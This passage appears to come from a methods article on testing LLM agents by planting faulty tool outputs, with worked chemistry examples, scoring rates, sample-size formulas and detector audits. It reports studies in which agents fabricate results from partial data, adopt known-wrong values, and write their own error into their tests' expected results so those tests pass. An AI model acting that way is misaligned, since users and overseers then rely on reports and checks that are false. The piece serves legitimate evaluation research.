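Late evidence still affected how runs ended. Of the 27 agents that read the reservation too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false message at the end, but 14 of the 17 that had seen the contradiction first and adopted the message anyway still did. But a late correction does not undo earlier actions. For example, a chemistry agent may already have started a dozen further calculations from the wrong energy.

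The timing also varied when the same agent repeated the same case. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the runs differed in whether the evidence appeared early, late or not at all, so an evaluator has to determine the timing from each trace. Three human reviewers agreed on the exact step of first reliance in 84 of the 86 runs where all three had located one, whereas the best automated judge found it in 51% of runs.

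### What can expose a fault in scientific output

For a scientific test, the evaluator needs a similar account of what would refute each fault. The running example allows these checks:

| Check | What the agent would find | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence log | C's energy was still changing when the program stopped | A calculation that converged to the wrong solution |
| File length and row counts | C's file lacks its closing lines | A complete file from another job |
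| File date and job number | A's file is older than the job | An old file that the system copied and gave a new date |
| Units | The three energies give −105 kJ/mol, whatever the tool's label says | A wrong energy in the right unit |
| Conservation of atoms | C contains every atom of A and B | An isomer, which has the same atoms |
| Known limit | A and B placed far apart have a joint energy of −230.500, but the faulty values add up to −230.560 | A fault in C |
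| Repeat call | A second calculation gives −80.200 for B | A fault that persists |
| Second method | Another method finds that the reaction releases energy | A fault smaller than the usual disagreement between methods |

The first five checks mostly involve reading existing tool output, while the last three require further calculations. When the agent checks a result with a second method, it should compare reaction energies, because total energies differ a lot between methods even when nothing is wrong.

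A convergence log can be strong evidence that a success message is false. The *HF* page of the manual for Psi4, a quantum chemistry program, gives an example in which the energy changes by 0.029 hartree at the second iteration and by less than a billionth of a hartree at the eighth. The unfinished energy for C is still 0.035 hartree from the correct value, so the log for C would normally end with changes far too large for convergence.

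A clean log is weak evidence that the answer is right. FACCTs' *Self-Consistent-Field (SCF)*, from the ORCA manual, explains that users can choose how strict the convergence criteria are, and warns that a solution can be a true local minimum without being the lowest one. Simulations can also converge without any warnings while solving the wrong equations, as *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) shows with five examples. If an evaluator plants a wrong energy and leaves the log clean, the log contains no sign of the error, so the evaluator must provide one elsewhere.

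When a fault persists, the agent needs another route to the answer, and Kaynar and colleagues designed one for every task. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave each chemistry lookup a separate 15% chance of a fault, so a second lookup would usually have exposed a wrong energy. Agents repeated only 2 of the 718 faulty lookups. If two values conflict, the agent can tell that something is wrong but needs a third call or another source to decide which value to trust.

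Agents sometimes notice natural errors in this way. During a benzene calculation in *El Agente Quntur*, the second step ran as a separate job and started from a different reference energy than the first step had produced. The agent discarded the result and reran both steps in one job. For pyrimidine, running both steps in one job also gave a consistent pair of energies but did not explain the original mismatch.

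A check can also look independent when it isn't. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter, then wrote the same error into the expected results of its own tests. The tests passed, but the code failed four of five benchmark checks. Similarly, if an agent verifies B's energy with a script that reads the same corrupted file, it confirms only that it copied the number correctly.

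Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, tested their agent with faults it could have noticed. The agent uses several programs to decide whether crystal structures are sound enough for simulation. The researchers altered some of the programs' verdicts in batches of 200 files, so that either 20 bad structures passed or 6 or 12 good ones failed. They also used 500 random batches to measure how many files each program normally rejects, and gave the agent those ranges. In every faulty batch, at least one program's rejection count fell outside its normal range.

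An unusual count was only a clue, however, because some of the 15 unaltered batches also looked odd. Some structures, for example, really did lack hydrogen atoms. The agent could check for a fault by rerunning the program, which returned the original verdict. An agent that treated every oddity as a fault would be penalized on the unaltered batches.

### The physics checks of AutoMOOSE's Skeptic

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a fuller set of scientific checks, used by a group of agents that run materials simulations. A Reviewer agent decides whether a simulation ran to completion, and a Skeptic agent then decides whether the result is credible by testing it against the physics it was supposed to follow.

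The first set of checks is for grain growth in copper. A metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and when it is hot the larger ones grow while others disappear. If N is the number of grains at time t and N₀ the number at the start, theory predicts

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt,

where k is a rate that increases with temperature. The second set is for an iron-chromium alloy that separates into an iron-rich and a chromium-rich phase.

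| Simulation | What the Skeptic requires |
|---|---|
| Copper | The run reaches its target time |
| Copper | The initial number of grains matches the request |
| Copper | The number of grains does not increase |
| Copper | 1/N follows a rising straight line, with R² of at least 0.90 |
| Copper, several temperatures | k rises with temperature, and its logarithm against 1/temperature follows a straight line, with R² of at least 0.90 |
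| Iron-chromium | The total amount of chromium drifts by at most 10 parts per million |
| Iron-chromium | The free energy falls overall, apart from tiny numerical fluctuations |
| Iron-chromium | The two phases approach 23.6% and 82.3% chromium |

*R² measures how well a line fits the data; 1 is a perfect fit.*

Chromium is conserved exactly, so a drift well above the limit is good evidence of a fault. Manna and colleagues' simulation drifted by about 6 parts per million and passed. But passing rules out only some faults. If an evaluator doubled the speed at which the atoms move, the alloy would still conserve chromium and should still separate into the same two phases, so the faulty simulation would probably pass all three iron-chromium checks.

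The growth law is a less dependable check because it describes the average behavior of many grains. In a demonstration with only 15 grains at 450 kelvin, the agent's simulation had an R² of 0.749, and a matching simulation written by a person had 0.750. Both would fail the Skeptic's threshold, although neither had a known fault. At 300 kelvin the grains did not grow at all, a physically reasonable result that would also fail a test requiring a positive rate.

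The same demonstration shows that a check can be too imprecise to detect a fault. The researchers set the activation energy, which controls how strongly the rate depends on temperature, to 0.230 electronvolts. Fitting the simulated rates gave 0.296 for the agent's runs and 0.267 for the human-written ones. Manna and colleagues needed 1,000 simulations, corrected for the size of the system, to recover 0.228. The ordinary scatter in a small set of runs would therefore hide a planted 10% error in the activation energy. An evaluator can find this out beforehand by applying the check to runs without a planted fault.

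On a benchmark of 25 grain-growth tasks, the Skeptic accepted exactly the 15 results that met the benchmark's criteria. The Skeptic and the benchmark both used the growth law with the same threshold, so their agreement is weak evidence of the Skeptic's accuracy. Four of the rejected simulations had finished and shown grain growth but fell short of the required R², and some of those rejections may have been false alarms. Manna and colleagues did not plant faults in finished results, so their benchmark doesn't show how many such faults the Skeptic would catch.

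*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports 56 failures across 134 test problems. Checks on units, stability and other features of the setup caught 48 of them before any code ran. Checks on the finished results, including conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits, caught six of the remaining eight. When an evaluator corrupts a finished result, only the checks on results can catch the error, because nothing was wrong with the setup.

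### Checks that need domain knowledge

An agent doesn't need to know chemistry to see that a file stops early, has the wrong date or contains fewer rows than the row count in its header. It can also repeat a call and compare the two numbers. Other checks require knowing what a correct result looks like.

The same output can be correct for one request and wrong for another. A stable molecule, for example, should have no imaginary frequencies, but a transition state, the highest-energy point on the path between two molecules, should have exactly one. *Cloudra* flags a calculated transition state with any other number. An agent that knows only that imaginary frequencies are suspicious will therefore sometimes raise a false alarm.

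Lee and Rondinelli require their agent to compare each energy with one from the simpler Hartree–Fock method. The more elaborate calculation should usually give a lower energy, but averaging over many electronic states can make its energy slightly higher. The agent must also check whether the selected orbitals have the intended symmetry, which requires understanding why those orbitals were chosen.

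A result that looks impossible may be valid, depending on how it was measured. In *Crucible* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry research tasks, an agent reported an energy barrier of −14.0 kilocalories per mole for a substitution reaction. A barrier can be negative when measured from the separate reactants in a gas, but not when measured from the loosely bound complex that forms just before the reaction. The task therefore has to specify the starting point before an evaluator can use a negative barrier as a fault.

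These cases make SSCBench's sufficiency condition harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a textbook fact counts as something the agent knows. One solution is to give the agent the rule. Lee and Rondinelli put theirs in the agent's instructions, and Chen and colleagues provided the normal ranges. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from eight checks, including units, symmetry and convergence, and ordinary code then runs the ones it chose. Supplying the rule makes the test fairer, but it also hints to the agent where to look, much like the cue to read back a reservation.

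An evaluator can separately test whether the model knows enough to recognize the fault, using an accept/reject task like the one Sun and colleagues used. If the model recognizes the fault there but relies on the faulty output during the fault injection test, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the failure. If it misses the fault both times, the fault injection test may be measuring its knowledge of chemistry more than how carefully it checks tool output.

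Some failures need no such test. In another *Crucible* task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next proposed a compound, and a tool reported that its molecular formula did not match the required one. The agent still ranked that compound first as the "most plausible real compound" and ranked a candidate with the correct formula second.

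## Planting the faults and comparing with clean runs

Once the evaluator has a fault that the agent could notice, the fault still has to reach the agent, and the evaluator needs to know what the agent would have done without it. For the wrong energy of B, the full procedure is:

1. Run the task several times with working tools and confirm that the agent reports about −105 kilojoules per mole.
2. Choose the injection point, here the first call that requests B's energy.
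3. Replace −80.200 with −80.260 in the reply to that call.
4. Log both numbers where the agent can't see them.
5. Check in the trace that the agent received −80.260 and that the same reply did not also contain −80.200.
6. Repeat the run. If chance decides which calls are faulty, use fixed seeds (starting numbers for the random generator) so that the draws can be reproduced.
7. Compare the results with new clean runs of the same task.

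### Starting from a task that works

The clean runs in step 1 catch mistakes in the test itself. Suresh Babu and Agrawal first ran all 100 tasks without faults, so that they would not blame a planted fault for a failure caused by a badly written task. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that answer questions about small data tables. They later recalculated the answers to 60 numerical tasks. Seven answers in their key were wrong and two ignored ties. Two more questions asked for the marketing channel with the best conversion rate but did not define the rate, and the correct answer depended on the definition.

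An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will probably pass a screening that requires one clean success, then fail about a fifth of its later runs even with no fault planted. The comparison therefore needs clean runs that weren't used to choose the task. In Kraishan's tests, the 63% agreement between the final states of two clean runs was an average across models. Agreement was 84% for the most consistent model and only 42% for three others. If each run with a fault had been compared with a single clean run, a harmless fault would have appeared to derail most of those three models' runs.

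### Where to put the fault

*When Agentic Executions Fail* defines each injection by its location, the condition that triggers it and the change it makes. Kaynar and colleagues specified a tool and a piece of text that the request had to contain, then planted the fault in the first matching call, so it came at the same point in the task for every agent. Kraishan instead set the earliest step at which a fault could occur. Wrong values appeared at a median of step 2, but renamed parameters appeared at step 5 because they could be injected only when the agent called a particular tool. Such differences in timing make it harder to compare faults.

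The evaluator can make the change in the tool's reply, in the stored data or in what the program actually does.

| Place | In the running example | What an agent finds if it investigates |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's reply | A proxy changes B's energy to −80.260 | The raw output file still gives −80.200 |
| The file or database | The evaluator edits B's output file | The file agrees with the reply, so only a new calculation or an unedited copy would disagree |
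| The program's effects | The job for A never runs, but the tool reports success | The file has an old date and job number, and there is no new output |

A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes messages in both directions. Tao and Yin's proxy runs the real tool, edits the reply and logs both versions, while the source tables stay intact. Mazumder and Lia also edit replies on the way to the agent. Editing only the reply keeps the correct answer well defined and lets the agent find it. If the evaluator changed the table itself, an agent could analyze it perfectly and still be marked wrong.

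The proxy could also affect the agent in unintended ways. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, checked for this by running each of 25 tasks with no proxy, with a proxy that changed nothing, and with one that planted faults. The do-nothing proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call and shifted average scores by at most 0.55 points out of 10, in no consistent direction.

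Changing the file or database makes the fault consistent across every tool that reads it. This is realistic for a damaged file or a denied permission, and it lets the agent examine the problem with ordinary commands. But it can destroy the raw data that the agent could have used to detect the fault.

Faults in a program's effects make the tool's message contradict the state of the system. In *SSCBench*, for example, the tool reports reservation changes that never happened. The evaluator must decide what happens if the agent tries such a change again. *SSCBench* recognizes a repeated attempt by its reservation, flights, cabin and payment method. Without such a rule, a second attempt might succeed, and the reservation would then no longer contradict the first message.

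Careless edits can reveal the fault to the agent. In the chemistry task that Adeniji and colleagues ran, faulty calculator results had at most four decimal places while correct ones were not rounded, so an agent could in principle have spotted the faulty ones without checking any chemistry. Iannillo and colleagues' proxy adds a label to altered replies so that logging software can recognize them, but the label would invalidate the test if the agent could read it.

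### One-time, persistent and random faults

A one-time fault affects a single call. If the agent asks for B's energy again, it gets −80.200, and the two numbers conflict. A persistent fault returns −80.260 every time, so repeating the call seems to confirm the wrong value. With random faults, each call has its own chance of going wrong, so a repeat usually returns the correct value.

How much a persistent fault hides depends on which calls it covers. Tao and Yin used scripts, without a language model, to test whether the correct answer could be recovered from the source rows in 119 tasks. The scripts recovered it in all 119 tasks with one-time faults. With persistent faults, they recovered it in all 108 single-table tasks but in only 2 of the 11 tasks that used several tables. In the other nine, the proxy had also corrupted the source rows.

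Random faults can be too rare to study. Iannillo and colleagues classified failures reported in 57,240 discussion threads about public tools, and set the mix of faults in their experiment to match. Intermittent faults, which come and go, made up 8% of the mix but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that agents encountered. A typical run made two tool calls, and an intermittent fault had at most a 10% chance of affecting each one. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore shows almost nothing about intermittent faults. A short calculation of the expected number of faults before the runs begin would reveal this problem.

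### Checking that the fault arrived

In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Agents triggered the partial-data fault in 307 runs, but it changed nothing in 84 of them. In some of those 84, the tool's reply had only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

The published rates include all these runs. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is 124 of 324 runs, but only 223 of the 324 contained altered data. If all 124 fabrications came from those 223 runs, the rate among them would be 56%. The published counts don't show how many did, so the effect of partial data remains uncertain.

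An edit can also fail to plant the intended fault. Tao and Yin audited 3,319 planted edits and flagged 204, mainly because a fault meant to reverse the sign of the answer had changed the first number in the reply instead. Some edits, such as changing 0 to −0.0, had no effect on the value. In a later test on a table of penguin measurements, four altered replies to a basic agent still contained the correct answer alongside the wrong one, so an agent could give the right answer without noticing the fault.

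Good logs make these problems easy to find. Adeniji and colleagues recorded the true and delivered output of every call, then replayed the calls from their seeds. The outputs matched in all 10,881 traces that contained a tool call. Kraishan tested the injector on every task before collecting data, and confirmed that clean runs had no injected faults and that each fault occurred exactly once.

Evaluators disagree about whether to count runs that the fault never reached. Kraishan excluded them, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 runs. Iannillo and colleagues kept them in their main result. Of their 450 runs with the fault-planting proxy, 55 received no fault. Average task scores fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them.

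The higher figure is closer to the effect of meeting a fault, but excluding runs also changes which behavior the test covers. In 29 of the 55 runs, the agent called no tools. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The purpose of the test determines whether that counts as robustness or as ignoring the tools, so it is best to report both figures.

### Agents that make more calls meet more faults

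Suppose that each call has a probability p of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that a run with n calls meets at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Adeniji and colleagues used p = 0.15, which gives:

| Calls in the run | Chance of at least one fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 96% | 3 |

Longer tasks therefore give an agent more chances to meet a fault, as Suresh Babu and Agrawal point out about their benchmark. Agents also differ in how often they call tools on the same task. On the same 30 arithmetic problems, nemotron-3-ultra made 1,148 calculator calls and met 174 faults, while gpt-oss-120b made 66 calls and met 9. An agent that repeats calculations to check them is also penalized, because each check can bring another fault.

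This makes it misleading to compare runs that had a fault with runs that didn't. Suppose faults don't affect an agent's accuracy on any problem. On the easy half of its problems, the agent makes 2 calls per run and gets 95% right. On the hard half, it makes 20 calls per run and gets 60% right. If each call has a 15% chance of a fault, 28% of the easy runs and 96% of the hard runs will have at least one. The runs with faults are then mostly hard ones and 68% correct, while the runs without faults are mostly easy ones and 93% correct. Faults seem to lower accuracy by 25 points even though they have no effect on it.

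Adeniji and colleagues solved this by dividing runs according to whether the *first* call was faulty. Chance decides this before the agent can struggle, so easy and hard problems should be equally common in both groups. For nemotron-3-ultra, the naive comparison gave a gap of about 26 points, most of which came from how it divided the runs. The first-call comparison gave a gap of 8.4 points (87.7% correct after a clean first call and 79.3% after a faulty one), with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 16.0.

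The correction measures only the effect of a faulty first call, not the total harm from faults, because later calls can be faulty in both groups. It is also imprecise, because only about 15% of runs fall into the faulty group. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by planting exactly one fault per run, in a call the task requires, although some agents will still manage without that call.

Counting faults doesn't help much either. In Iannillo and colleagues' data, completed runs that encountered more faults scored no worse than those that encountered fewer. Most faults began with the first call and persisted, so the damage came early. Agents that kept calling the tools encountered more faults but still produced partial answers.

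### Interrupted runs and reruns that disagree

An agent can behave differently from run to run even when fixed seeds make the faults reproducible. Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Adeniji and colleagues happened to run 948 questions twice under identical conditions at this setting. For Mistral-Large-3, the two answers were either both correct or both incorrect in 99.0% of cases, compared with 92.1% for gpt-oss-20b. A single pair of runs, one clean and one faulty, can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the fault.

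Step limits also make results harder to interpret. Nemotron-3-ultra answered correctly in 83.1% of 1,000 arithmetic runs, but in 95.3% of the runs where it gave any answer. The 128 runs without an answer hit the step limit or stopped early. When the researchers tried different limits on 30 problems, the model solved 21 in the original run with the standard limits and 27 in each of two reruns with new seeds. With only the first run, they might have concluded that larger limits help.

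Runs that hit a limit should normally count as failures, because faults can cause agents to reach it. Kraishan limited each run to 15 tool calls. Agents reached that limit in 23% of clean runs and 32% of runs with a renamed parameter, so excluding these runs would hide part of the fault's effect.

Mistral-Large-3 lost 340 of its 1,000 arithmetic runs to errors in the software that serves the model. The planted faults could not have caused 319 of these failures, which happened before the agent had seen any tool output. Adeniji and colleagues excluded all runs that failed because of serving errors and reported how many runs remained.

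On the clean chemistry task, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% when serving errors counted as wrong answers and 97% when they were excluded. These errors occurred when the model requested several lookups at once and the server returned some of the tool calls as plain text instead of carrying them out. The remaining runs may therefore have been easier than average, so 97% may be slightly too high.

### How many runs a comparison needs

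Suppose that one agent adopts a planted fault in a share p₁ of exposed runs and another does so in a share p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

exposed runs per agent. For rates of 40% and 25%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150. If each run makes six calls with a 15% fault rate, only 62% of runs will be exposed, so the evaluator has to start about 240.

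| Adoption rates | Exposed runs per agent | Runs to start per agent, if 62% are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | 130 |
| 40% and 25% | 150 | 240 |
| 40% and 30% | 355 | 570 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,470 | 2,360 |

*Rounded.*

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the evaluator must multiply the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each task is run five times and the correlation is 0.3, the evaluator needs 330 exposed runs instead of 150, spread over 66 tasks. New tasks therefore add more information than extra repeats. Giving both agents the same tasks also helps, because a hard task then affects both.

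Many published comparisons are too small to distinguish between agents that differ by a few points. Iannillo and colleagues tested two models in 225 runs each with the fault-planting proxy. The smaller model completed 95.6% of its runs and the larger one 91.1%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 9.3 points. The larger model was also 2.2 points behind in the clean runs, so the faults could account for only about half of the gap.

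## Scoring whether the agent noticed

An agent that receives −80.260 for B and still reports −105 kilojoules per mole has avoided the error, but the evaluator can't tell how from the answer alone. The agent may have repeated the calculation, or it may have taken a number from somewhere else without noticing the conflict. An agent that reports +53 may have checked B's energy and still kept the wrong value. "Noticed" covers several outcomes, and the evaluator has to score them separately because a run can have one without the others.

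### Five runs of the same task

Here are five invented runs. In each, the first call for B returns −80.260, and any repeat returns the correct −80.200.

1. The agent subtracts and reports +53.
2. The agent runs B again, gets −80.200, reports −105 and tells the chemist that the first result was wrong.
3. The agent saw −80.200 in a project file earlier in the task. It uses that number, reports −105 and doesn't mention the conflict.
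4. The agent runs B again and gets −80.200, but it subtracts with −80.260 anyway and reports +53.
5. The agent tells the chemist that B's energy looks wrong and stops without giving a reaction energy.

| Run | Correct answer | Adoption | Re-check | Silent correction | Disclosure | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
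| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The rates of correct answers, adoption, re-checks and disclosure are all 40%, but each counts a different pair of runs. Scoring only the answers would rate runs 2 and 3 as equally good, although the chemist learns about the broken tool only in run 2. It would also rate runs 1 and 5 as equally bad, although most chemists would rather have no number than a wrong one.

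### A rate for each outcome

A percentage means little until the reader knows which runs it leaves out. These definitions mostly follow the published tests:

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The fault reached the agent | All runs with a planted fault |
| Correct answer | The final answer matches the true one | All runs, and separately the exposed runs |
| Adoption | The agent used the faulty value as fact | Exposed runs |
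| Override | The agent used the faulty value as fact | Exposed runs of tasks that it can solve without the tool |
| Re-check | The agent acted to test the output | Exposed runs |
| Silent correction | The agent used another value, with no re-check and no comment | Exposed runs that show which value it used |
| Disclosure | The agent told the user that this output looked wrong | Exposed runs |
| Stopping | The agent gave no answer to the task | Exposed runs |
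| Adoption after a re-check | The agent tested the output and still used the faulty value | Exposed runs with a re-check |
| False alarm | The agent reported a fault | Clean runs |

Yang and colleagues' override rate distinguishes an agent that gives up a correct answer from one that had little choice but to trust the tool. They count a task as solvable if the model gets it right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

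Published rates with similar names can have different denominators. Tao and Yin divide the number of runs in which the agent adopts the fault after a re-check by all exposed runs, while the table divides it by only the runs with a re-check. If an agent re-checks in 20 of 100 exposed runs and adopts the fault in 10 of those 20, their rate is 10% and the table's is 50%. Their rate measures how common the problem is across exposed runs, and the table's measures how often the agent adopts the fault despite re-checking.

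An agent that adopts a corrupted result after re-checking it has not necessarily ignored good evidence, because the re-check may also have returned corrupted data. In 1,572 runs where later tool calls could also be faulty, Tao and Yin's scorer counted 101 cases where the agent re-checked a corrupted result and still adopted it. In 78 of them, every relevant follow-up check had also returned corrupted data. An evaluator should therefore record both whether the agent re-checked and what the re-check returned.

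Whether an agent counts as having adopted the planted value also depends on which steps the evaluator checks. Yang and colleagues look for the value in the final answer, whereas *SSCBench* counts any step that relies on it. If an agent starts a further calculation with −80.260 but later discovers the error and reports −105, *SSCBench* would record an adoption and Yang and colleagues would not. Checking the final answer may be enough for an agent that only writes a report, but the earlier steps also matter if the agent launches expensive jobs or changes a database.

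An agent can mention a wrong value without adopting it. If it writes "the tool returned −80.260, which conflicts with the log", it has noticed the problem, but a careless scorer may find the wrong number in the text and count a failure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this mistake in a multi-agent test. Three new automated judges labeled 10,992 items twice, once for whether the agent mentioned a wrong fact and once for whether it asserted it. The original judge's flags agreed much better with the mention labels than with the assertion labels, so it had largely been detecting mentions instead of assertions.

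Tao and Yin count disclosure only when the agent names a specific discrepancy or implausible result, so a general remark that results "may need verification" doesn't qualify. The warning also has to appear in what the user reads, because agents sometimes doubt an output in their reasoning and then pass it on without comment. Kaynar and colleagues include runs with no answer among their honest failures, but such runs don't count as disclosure by themselves, because an agent can run out of steps without warning the user.

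### Clean runs and false alarms

Suppose a fault reaches the agent in 100 runs, and the evaluator adds 100 clean runs of the same tasks. The agent's reports might look like this:

| | Agent reports a fault | Agent reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reached the agent | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| Clean run | 10 false alarms | 90 correct silences |

The hit rate is 60/100, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 10/100, or 10%. The difference between them, 50 percentage points, measures how much the agent's warnings depend on there being a fault. Now compare this agent with one that ends every answer by saying that B's energy looks wrong:

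| Agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 75% |
| Always complains | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Never complains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

An agent that reports a fault on every run gets a perfect detection score, but its warnings can't help a chemist tell bad tool output from good. A test that includes only runs with injected faults would rank this agent first, so evaluators also need clean runs, where they can count false alarms.

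Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean runs that the agent correctly leaves alone. Chen and colleagues used it for their crystal-structure agent, tested on 9 faulty and 15 unaltered batches. An agent that never intervened would have scored 62.5% (15 out of 24) on ordinary accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy. They also judged the agent by its actions instead of its words. It failed an unaltered batch if it held back any file or reran a whole validation step, but it could rerun a sample of files without penalty.

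A re-check in a clean run isn't a false alarm, because a cautious scientist also repeats some calculations that turn out to be fine. The evaluator should still count these re-checks. If an agent repeats 30% of calculations in both clean and faulty runs, the faults had no visible effect on its checking.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate also makes some published detection rates less impressive. For Kraishan's agents, the detection rate on silent faults was only 32 points above the false-alarm rate.

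False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where faults are rarer than in a test. Suppose 1 run in 100 has a fault and the agent keeps its 60% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 runs it would raise 60 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, so a chemist would soon start ignoring them.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because the software can produce errors of its own in a clean run, where no fault was injected. An agent that reports such an error deserves credit, so evaluators should investigate alarms in clean runs before counting them against the agent.

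### Silent correction in the calculator audit

Adeniji and colleagues tested how well automatic labels describe what agents do. Their agents solved school-level arithmetic word problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result on 15% of calls. Wrong whole numbers were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighboring digits swapped, and other wrong numbers were off by 5%. The instructions told the agents to use the calculator but didn't warn them about errors. Eight models each attempted 500 problems twice, for up to 1,000 traces per model.

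One detector followed each faulty result through the next 30 steps. It recorded whether the agent used the faulty value, replaced it with the true one, or left too little evidence to tell. Events in the first two groups are called decidable. A second detector counted a re-check whenever the agent repeated a calculation from an earlier step. An event counted as a silent correction if the agent replaced the faulty value without repeating the calculation or using any of 19 phrases that suggest it had noticed a problem.

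In one trace from Claude Opus 4.8, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent used 6 instead and reached the right answer, but it didn't mention the discrepancy, so the re-check detector had nothing to record.

| Model | Used the faulty value | Silently corrected it | Traces with a re-check | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10 | 85 | 1 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 57 | 6 | 94 |
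| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 42 | 16 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63 | 37 | 0 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 36 | 13 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 22 | 18 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 18 | 15 | 87 |
| Nemotron-3-ultra | 2 | 10 | 28 | 83 |

*Percentages. The first two columns are shares of decidable fault events. The last two are shares of all traces without serving errors, including traces that met no fault.*

Llama-3.1-70B used the faulty value in 63% of decidable events, while Mistral-Large-3 used it in 10% and silently corrected it in 85%. Both models almost never repeated a calculation, so the re-check rate makes them look equally careless and misses nearly all of Mistral's recoveries.

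An agent can silently correct a wrong value only when it can find the right one on its own. These models could do the sums without a tool, but their behavior changed sharply in the chemistry runs, where they couldn't recompute the energies.

The results also depend on whether the evaluator counts events or runs. Nemotron-3-ultra often called the calculator repeatedly, so a few long runs contributed many of its 1,006 decidable events. It used the faulty value in 2.3% of those events, but in 6.4% of the runs that had at least one decidable event. An evaluator who wants to know how often a user would be affected should report the figure per run.

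The detector's rules also affect the score. In a smaller pilot, the first version could not classify 12 of 17 fault events for gpt-oss-20b. After the researchers extended it to recognize values inside longer expressions and in the agent's text, only 2 of the 17 events in the same traces remained unclassified. Even a missing space could cause an error. The detector parsed "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, so it missed the agent's reuse of a faulty 142.

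### Why the re-check label was unreliable

One of the researchers then checked the automatic labels by reviewing 90 of the 180 pilot traces. The labels for correct answers and for the value the agent carried forward matched the review every time. This agreement likely overstates the labels' accuracy, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and the team had revised the detector for carried values using some of the same traces.

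The re-check label did worse. It matched the review in 67 of 81 comparable traces, or 83%, which sounds acceptable until one sees how the labels were distributed. These counts follow from the published totals:

| | Reviewer saw a re-check | Reviewer saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reported a re-check | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector reported none | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

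A detector that never reported a re-check would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 traces, or 93%. Agreement is easy when nearly every label is "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the detector said "yes" in 16 of 81 traces and the reviewer in 6 of 81, so

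pₑ = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) = 0.758,

and κ = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29. The detector that always says "no" has a kappa of zero.

*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule and a language model on whether tool outputs supported the agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model 6.4%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

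In Adeniji and colleagues' audit, 12 of the 14 disagreements arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, although an agent stuck in a loop repeats calculations without testing anything. The other two involved agents that explained why a result was wrong but didn't rerun the calculation. Ten of the 14 came from Nemotron-3-ultra, the model that looped most. It also has the highest re-check rate in the table above, which may partly reflect looping rather than deliberate checking.

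Better detector code would not solve the whole problem, because human annotators also disagreed about re-checks. Two annotators who could not see any labels read 40 randomly chosen pilot traces and agreed about re-checks in 30 of them. The kappa between them was 0.29, no better than the detector's agreement with the first reviewer. Their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. On individual fault events, they agreed about which value the agent had carried forward in 32 of 35 cases, but they agreed about whether it had silently corrected the fault in only 24 of 42.

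Many of those disagreements were about what counts as a silent correction. In eight events, the agent repeated the faulty calculation and then moved on without comment. One annotator called this a silent correction, while the other didn't, because the agent had made a second call. The published shares of silent correction are therefore approximate. According to the two annotators, 75% to 87% of the events the detector flagged were real silent corrections, and the detector found an estimated 50% to 71% of all silent corrections. These errors are too small to explain why the share ranges from 10% to 85% across models.

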